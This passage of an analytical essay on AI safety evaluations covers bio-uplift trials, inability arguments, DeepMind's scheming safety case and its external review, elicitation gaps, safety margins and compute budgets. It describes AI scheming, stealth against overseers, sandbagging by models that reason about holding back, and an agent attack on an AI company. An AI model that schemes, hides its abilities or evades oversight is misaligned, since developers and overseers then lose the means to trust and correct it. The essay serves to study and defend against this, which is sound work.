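Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that “tacit knowledge” covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. By their estimates, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills. They also point to the 7,500 students who enter an international biology competition each year, though students usually have teachers and teammates to correct them.

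The trial partly supports each side. More than half of the participants with only the internet completed a task that the researchers had expected to be hard for anyone without a mentor. Yet only 9 of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks in eight weeks, so people who learn one skill quickly may still fail to finish a project that needs several.

People can also learn from written guidance some of what once required a mentor. Revill and Jefferson (2023) argue that information and communications technology has already eroded parts of the tacit knowledge barrier. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4o how expert mathematics tutors responded to pupils' mistakes and asked it to write down the steps the experts seemed to follow. Beginners given these steps came closer to the experts' scores than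 beginners given steps that experts had described themselves.

A tutor's written reply contains most of the skill that Cho and colleagues were studying, and the model could read it. But a transcript doesn't capture how a technician moves their hands or notices that something looks wrong. A model might learn more from video, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

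### Test scores and completed work

Models' high scores on biology tests helped create the expectation that they would make a large difference in the laboratory. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports results from a 322-question test on troubleshooting virology experiments. Experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. Beginners using models scored 28%, about half what recent models scored alone, on a test that involved no laboratory work. One of the trial's authors told the newspaper that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong", which a beginner may be unable to notice.

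Large gains in written plans can't substitute for a measurement of completed work. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. The laboratory trial found no significant difference in completing the core tasks. Because these were separate experiments with different participants, comparing their results doesn't measure how much of the benefit is lost between planning and doing.

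More realistic tests may narrow this gap. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data because existing tests, which use images and charts chosen for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. Doing well at interpreting unclear results still doesn't show that an agent can produce good results.

Someone who completes a laboratory task may still face other obstacles to causing harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to imagine that a repeat of the trial found that models made success five times as likely. Given that result, they forecast only a doubling of the chance of an outbreak caused by people. They evidently expected other obstacles to remain, as in the five-step example.

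The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners seeking biological weapons. A trial with real participants could have informed those decisions, but it took longer than the interval between model releases.

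### Robots, accomplices and hired help

Attackers who lack a practical skill can recruit someone who has it. The model then only has to help with the steps that person can't do. In the five-step example, an accomplice who succeeds at the fifth step 60% of the time raises the overall chance from 6.6% to 39%. Recruiting people also carries risks, including that a recruit will reveal the plan.

Robots may eventually do more of the work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, the two companies connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and asked it to find a cheaper way of making a harmless test protein. The system tried more than 36,000 recipes and cut the cost by 40% from the previous best published result. People loaded and unloaded the supplies. They also chose the goal and set the limits of the experiment, a Ginkgo co-founder explains in Buntz's *A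 team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (2026).

Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, accepts that automated laboratories could reduce the competence an attacker needs. These laboratories are not yet a common substitute for competence. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, of whom 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork and 1% in the laboratory. Ginkgo now lets scientists describe an experiment in plain language and get a price for running it on its robots. A company that sells such a service can check its customers and refuse suspicious orders, so an attacker who uses one to make up for a lack of skill may be more likely to be noticed.

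### Slow or missing feedback

A programming agent can run its code, see an error within seconds, and try again hundreds of times in a day. An experiment with living material may take weeks to give a result. Some plans provide no useful feedback until someone carries them out in full, and a failure then may not reveal which part was wrong.

The project with GPT-5 used robots to run six rounds of experiments in six months, with roughly 6,000 recipes in each. More robots could test more recipes in each round, but they wouldn't make the reactions finish sooner. A problem that needs 30 rounds, each depending on the last, would take two and a half years at that pace, even with unlimited robots.

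Better elicitation could reduce the number of rounds by getting the model to choose more informative experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this skill with 20 decisions from real laboratory records. Agents saw the evidence available at the time and had to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria that experts had derived from the laboratory's decisions. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the relevant knowledge but weren't using it. This suggests an elicitation gap, though a good hint may contain the judgement the test was supposed to measure. The scores are also rough, because each agent had only one run per task.

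The GPT-5 project's largest improvement came when the model got internet access, a computer and tools for analysing data. The researchers improved some of the biological ingredients at the same time, so it's unclear how much the tools contributed. Faster instruments, or simulations accurate enough to replace some experiments, would reduce the wait for experimental results. But accurate simulations need data, and Olvera points out that for unfamiliar biological designs, people would first have to produce that data through slow trial and error.

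### Information that no agent can obtain

Some tasks depend on a fact that isn't in the model's weights, its documents or anything its tools can observe. If the available evidence leaves N possibilities equally likely, no solver can have a better than 1/N chance of picking the right one in a single guess. Suppose a device has a random eight-digit code and locks permanently after five wrong guesses. Even a very capable model has at most a five in 100 million chance of unlocking it, which is no better than guessing five different codes at random.

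This limit is much firmer than a low test score because it applies to every method that uses the same evidence. But it no longer holds once the evidence changes. For example, an insider who knows the code can reveal it, and a fault in the device might leak part of it.

People may also be wrong about what the evidence contains. In Redwood Research's example of recognising an anonymous author, the text contained the identifying information, even if no human reader could see it. Better elicitation can therefore sometimes reveal information that people thought was missing, but it can't supply a measurement that nobody has made. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that language models can't run experiments to create new empirical knowledge, though a model with a robotic laboratory can partly get around this.

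The future is harder to observe than a secret. In some systems, small errors in measuring the present grow until they ruin a forecast. If an error doubles every d days, a forecast stays useful for

T = d × log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ initial error).

If errors in a forecast double every two days, instruments that are 1,000 times more accurate extend the forecast by about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only 20 more. A more capable model can correct a poor forecasting method, but with the same measurements it can't forecast past the limit set by their accuracy.

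### Problems that are hard for any solver

A solver can have all the information it needs and still lack the time to use it. For example, there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible round trips through 60 places, so no computer could find the shortest by checking them one by one.

If a method's work doubles with each unit added to the size of the problem, a computer a million times faster, or a token budget a million times larger, lets it handle problems only about 20 units larger. Better elicitation therefore makes little difference if it only adds speed. A better algorithm can make the work grow more slowly, and a capable model might discover one, as mathematicians did for breaking an encryption scheme that had resisted attack for eleven years. Quantum computers, if people can build large enough ones, would also make certain problems much easier.

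Computer scientists believe that many problems have no fast general solution, but for most of them nobody has proved it. The theory also usually concerns a problem's hardest cases, and other cases may be easier. For example, researchers have found the shortest route through some sets of tens of thousands of places, using methods that rule out most of the enormous number of possible routes without checking each one.

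When a problem is computationally hard, an attacker may be able to settle for an approximate solution or avoid the problem. A route 5% longer than the shortest is good enough for most purposes, and someone who steals an encryption key does not need to break the cipher. So anyone who argues that a harmful outcome is infeasible because a problem is computationally hard must also show that the attacker has to solve that problem exactly and cannot avoid it.

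## Claims of inability in safety decisions

When developers decide whether to release a model, their evidence is usually a set of evaluations in which it failed to show a dangerous capability. They seldom have a limit as firm as the impossibility of guessing a random code. To justify release on the basis of those failures, they need an inability argument, which claims that the system can't cause the harm in question even without safeguards. Some developers include one in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries also use safety cases.

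### A template from 2024

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to write out an inability argument in full. They noted that developers already relied largely on these arguments, sometimes without stating them. Their template starts with the claim that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and breaks this claim down until each part is specific enough to test.

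The developer first writes risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The risk is unacceptable if the AI model raises that person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next kind of attacker. Developers should test at least the risk models that take the least skill. Goemans and colleagues reason that if an AI model can't help with these, it is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere.

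That reasoning works better for people than for language models, whose abilities can be very uneven. As with Cooling Tower, a model's failure on the ordinary part of a task may be no evidence of whether it can do the specialised part.

The developer then chooses proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues propose two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. To set the threshold, evaluators measure how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search, ideally in experiments with real people. But volunteers may be less determined than attackers, and evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model happens to do badly.

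Next, the developer has to show that a low score isn't the result of weak elicitation. How much effort this takes depends on the attacker. For the most sophisticated attackers, evaluators should combine the best available prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and keep revising them until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little improvement. Ideally, they stop only when no known approach would predictably yield a large gain. This rule can't account for scaffolds invented after the evaluation.

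Goemans and colleagues therefore set the threshold conservatively, so that somewhat better performance in the real world would still not be dangerous. This margin has to cover both attackers' secret improvements and better training data, such as a state's private collection of software vulnerabilities.

The conclusion depends on every step. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in each of the risk models, the proxy tasks, the thresholds, the elicitation and the margin. The chance that all five hold is about 77% if the doubts are independent, 95% if they overlap completely, and 75% if they don't overlap at all. The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later work add probabilities.

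Parts of the template are already out of date. Goemans and colleagues thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but Jang and colleagues have since found leading models reasoning explicitly about holding back. The template also suggests drawing tasks from Cybench, which is now too easy to support an inability argument for a model like GPT-5.5.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

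Google DeepMind published an inability case in 2025 about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both situational awareness and stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming.

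Stealth here means acting without overseers noticing. Situational awareness means knowing facts about how developers train, deploy and monitor language models, using those facts to achieve a goal, and seeking out more. DeepMind supported the second premise with evaluations on proxy tasks, which it released for others to use.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining DeepMind's safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) praise DeepMind for publishing the case and stating its argument unusually clearly. DeepMind explained the intent of its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft.

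The reviewers had trouble working out exactly what DeepMind was claiming. The case didn't define severe harm, so they adopted their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths from a single incident. They couldn't tell whether "the model" meant only the weights or also a scaffold, memory and tools. DeepMind had limited the case to internal deployment, but that could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

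The period of validity was also vague. DeepMind expected the case to cover immediate successors within four months, but gave no measurable condition that would end that period sooner. The reviewers considered this a fundamental problem because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that DeepMind said were missing. For example, an agent that understands its situation is more useful.

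#### Whether harm requires stealth

Scheming is covert by definition, so a scheming model needs some stealth, but how much is disputed. DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers called this an intuitive analogy with little evidence to support it.

They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

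Both incidents show that a single harmful change can get through ordinary checks when nobody is trying to hide it. This makes it harder to argue that only an exceptionally stealthy model could get one through. The incidents don't show that a saboteur would succeed, because they were accidents and Knight Capital's reported loss was below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm.

#### Whether Gemini lacked the abilities

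The reviewers also asked how much more likely the test results would be if Gemini lacked each ability than if it had it. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth needed to cause harm in real use. They reached the same verdicts on situational awareness. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, which matters especially when the concern is that a model might deceive its developer.

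The reviewers based these judgements on the standard they considered appropriate for a high-stakes deployment. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini or had written it only as research, and the gaps matter much less if it was only research. They also said that the shortcomings reflected the state of the field.

#### The proposal to drop the inability argument

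An overlapping team, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), then tried to reuse DeepMind's case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. In their exercise, a fictional robotics company wants to use a programming agent based on Gemini 2.5. The company's limits are far stricter than DeepMind's. It wants less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm from three months' use, and it counts a single death or a loss above $10 million as unacceptable.

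DeepMind's case was little help to the company because its first premise assumed that Google's oversight was in place, which it isn't for a customer who buys access to the model. Barrett and colleagues argue that DeepMind's inability case was really a control case, meaning one that depends on safeguards. They also list weaknesses in the tests. On two of the five stealth tasks, for example, the comparison with people gave the opposite result. They see "a strong case for removing the inability related branch" and expect to leave it out of any future version.

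This recommendation comes from a 12-week exercise about an invented company, and the team had not yet gathered evidence that the proposed safeguards would work. The exercise shows that DeepMind's argument added little to this case, but not that inability arguments are useless. Barrett and colleagues say that a genuine inability argument, with no assumptions about oversight, would be very useful to customers because it would remain valid wherever they used the model. They doubt that such arguments will work for the most capable models, and cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

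### Upper bounds and conditional bounds

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raise a more general objection, which applies even to a well-defined case. They argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. Evaluators have no principled way to know whether their elicitation is as good as possible, so a better scaffold or more training might always raise the score. Barnett and Thiergart cite Project Naptime, with which GPT-4 Turbo scored 71% even with a single attempt at each task.

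Barnett and Thiergart add that a model can learn from text it reads during use. Suppose a dangerous task needs four skills, and a model narrowly fails a test of each one. Despite these reassuring results, a few documents or worked examples might be enough to bring all four skills up to the required level. Barnett and Thiergart think more thorough testing can't solve these problems as long as evaluators measure capability only by observing behaviour.

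If the claim is that no method will ever elicit a capability, they are right that failed evaluations alone can't establish it. But developers rarely need to know the most that anyone could ever get from a model. They can make a conditional claim about a named actor A and a date D:

S(M, E, B) < T for every method E and budget B that A can use before D.

This takes only human-bounding elicitation, so evaluators have to match the named actor but don't have to find the best possible method.

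#### Misuse of a secured model

The conditional claim is easiest to support when the weights are secure and the concern is misuse by customers. Customers can only send prompts and build scaffolds, while evaluators can also fine-tune the model or test a version that the developer never trained to refuse. If evaluators still fail, an amateur with fewer resources will probably fail too.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations can assess this kind of risk in principle. In 2024 they argued that existing evaluations were not good enough, because evaluators were very likely to overlook important routes to harm or to elicit too little of a model's capability. So the disagreement about misuse is over whether evaluators are in fact better than the attackers, and more effort and better security could change the answer.

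The conditional claim is harder to support for states, partly because their capabilities are usually secret. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a state has little reason to use a model weaker than its own experts, though it might still want one that could automate attacks on a large scale.

#### Released weights and systems acting alone

Once a model's weights are public, evaluators lose most of their advantage over attackers, and an expiry date on a claim of inability is of little use because the developer can't withdraw the model. The developer can still report how much training the model resisted. Readers can use this to estimate roughly how much training an attack with the same methods would need, but it gives them little basis for predicting how long the model will remain that hard to attack.

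A model that pursues its own goals is a different problem, because there is no outside attacker whose staff and budget evaluators can compare with their own. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such a model might use its abilities much better than evaluators can elicit them. The model may also be dangerous before it is tested, if its developer uses it internally or lets it act during training.

A developer can cap the tokens and tools that a deployed system receives, which limits B and E. The developer's argument then depends on the system staying within those caps as well as on the model's inability.

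### The burden of proof in two decisions

In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide how to treat Astra, a model it was still developing. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model has Critical cyber capability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), early results were strong enough that the company "cannot rule out" this level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements while testing continued.

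Less than four weeks later, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them.

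The two announcements rest on different standards of proof. In August, OpenAI took precautions because it couldn't show that Astra was below the threshold. By September, it had seen Astra succeed, so it no longer had to argue about what better elicitation might find. If its suspicion in August had been wrong, OpenAI would have lost some weeks of work on a model it could still release.

Anthropic faced a similar question about chemical and biological weapons before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. It judged that the model had reached its CB-1 level, at which a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic released the related Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards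 as an earlier model, and limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to people and organisations it had vetted.

"Cannot rule out" and "falls short, with some uncertainty" can describe the same evidence. A developer that put the chance that its model exceeded a capability threshold at 20% could honestly say either. The first wording would lead it to take precautions, while the second might not. To compare such decisions, readers need to know how probable the capability must be before the developer takes precautions.

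The threshold also affects what evidence a developer can get. OpenAI could watch Astra find real flaws on test computers, but no responsible developer will let a team build a new biological weapon to see whether a model can replace an expert. A developer that waited for a direct demonstration before declaring CB-2 might never declare it, so the decision has to depend on how strong the evidence from failed elicitation attempts is.

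MCNAIR's outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 found that the decision depended mostly on the models' failures in red-teaming by experts and non-experts. The models had not supplied good enough strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. These failures are evidence of the most those testers could get from the models in the time they had. CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams, which are the hardest attackers for a small group of testers to imitate.

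Anthropic had also reported doubts in June, when it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", according to a copy of its report. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic again judged that a new model, Claude Opus 5, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. If the evaluators used similar methods each time, the same blind spot could have affected every finding.

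### Margins, precursors and retesting

A safety margin is the distance between the score at which a developer takes precautions and the score at which it expects the model to be dangerous. It has to cover the elicitation gap, improvements in methods before the next test, and sampling error.

Suppose a model would be dangerous if it could solve 80% of a set of tasks. Evaluators estimate from tests on models with hidden abilities that their methods miss about 8 points. They expect better methods to add 4 points a year, so they allow 2 more for the six months until they retest. Sampling error adds about 8 more at 95% confidence, given 100 independent tasks and a score near 60%. The total margin is 18 points, so the developer should act when the measured score reaches 62%.

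With only ten tasks, sampling error alone would be about 25 points. The margin would grow to 35 points, and the developer would have to act at 45%. A small test can still support a cautious decision, but it will delay many harmless models.

Adding the three allowances together is cautious, since all three are unlikely to be at their worst at the same time. But the first is only as reliable as the tests on hidden abilities, and the second holds only if methods improve steadily. A new scaffold that added 20 points at once would exceed the 18-point margin.

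#### Early warning signs

Developers also look for precursors, which are easier abilities that they expect a model to develop before the dangerous one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a related method from Gemini 2.5 Pro's documentation, in which Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below the critical capability levels. If a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that the models it develops before the next regular test will stay below the critical level.

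Barnett and Thiergart identify two ways that testing for a precursor can fail to give early warning of a dangerous ability. The dangerous ability may follow the precursor by less than the interval between tests. Or the two may appear together because of a common cause, such as an improvement in elicitation.

Suppose a dangerous ability appears four months after a precursor, and the developer tests every six months. If the timing is random, there is a one in three chance that no test falls between the two. If new safeguards take two months to prepare, the developer gets enough warning only one time in three. Testing every two months would always give enough warning, as long as the tests reliably detect the precursor and the four-month estimate is right.

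The interval between one capability level and the next can be short. OpenAI first treated a model as having High cyber capability, the level below Critical, in February 2026, and classified Astra as Critical on 1 September. These are the dates of OpenAI's decisions, so the abilities may have appeared earlier. Still, a company that tested once a year could have missed the whole interval.

A fixed testing schedule isn't enough if the system changes between tests. The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend naming events that require a new assessment, including model updates, unexpected jumps in capability, wider deployment and new information about threats. By the same reasoning, a much better public scaffold should also require one, even if the developer has changed nothing.

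### Choosing the budget

In his 2026 talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the AI researcher Noam Brown argues that single-number benchmarks obscure trends that matter for safety, because models do better when they can use more computing power to answer. He proposes plotting performance against the computing power used, and updating companies' preparedness frameworks to account for realistic use of large computing budgets.

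Safety evaluations typically cost less than $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million running a model, according to lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning. The slides recommend projecting evaluation results to larger budgets.

Going from $100 to $10 million is five tenfold increases. If each one added 9 points, roughly the rate that McFadyen and colleagues' results imply for TerminalBench, a model that scored 40% at $100 would reach 85%. If each added about 1 point, the rate for SWE-Bench Pro, it would reach 45%. Evaluators who tested only at $100 would not know which projection to use.

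Extending a line that far is risky, even with a measured slope. Scores may level off, and only so much money can be spent on a single attempt because the model has to write its reasoning in sequence. Waiting time eventually becomes a bottleneck, according to the slides. Parallel attempts are quicker but use computing less efficiently. A developer could run every task at $10, $100 and $1,000, and a few of the most important at $10,000, before deciding how far to trust the projection.

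The right maximum spending depends on the actor. A few thousand dollars may be more than enough for a claim about amateurs, but $10 million may be too little for a claim about states. A developer that can't afford to test anywhere near that level should limit its claim to weaker actors.

### Rewriting "the model cannot do it"

Suppose a developer wants to say that its model can't break into a corporate network. With invented results, a claim that evidence could support might read:

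> A criminal group that can reach this version of the model only through the developer's service, using publicly known prompts and scaffolds, has at most a 5% chance of completing the 32-step test network in five attempts of 50 million tokens each. Evaluators trained away the model's refusals, then made 299 independent attempts with the same token limit per attempt, and all failed. If the true success rate per attempt were 1% or more, all 299 would fail less than 5% of the time. The claim expires on 1 April 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model, a much better scaffold appears or anyone else obtains the weights.

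| Part of the claim | What it specifies | What the developer must also show |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Public prompts and scaffolds | Evaluators tried the best of them, and the model did its best |
| Budget | Five attempts of 50 million tokens | The service can enforce this limit |
| Error rate | 5%, for success rates of 1% or more | The attempts were independent |
| Actor | A criminal group without the weights | The evaluators were at least as skilled |
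| Expiry | 1 April 2027, or an earlier change | Somebody is watching for those changes |

AISI paid an average of about $10 for an attempt of this size, so the 299 attempts would cost about $3,000 in tokens. To check that the model wasn't hiding its ability, the developer could run the same procedure on 20 models trained to conceal a similar skill. If the procedure recovered the skill in all 20, its sensitivity to that kind of concealment would be at least 86%, at 95% confidence.

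The claim is about the test network, so extending it to real companies would require evidence that their networks are at least as hard to break into. It also doesn't cover a foreign intelligence service. If one stole the weights, the claim would no longer hold from that day, even if the developer didn't discover the theft until much later.
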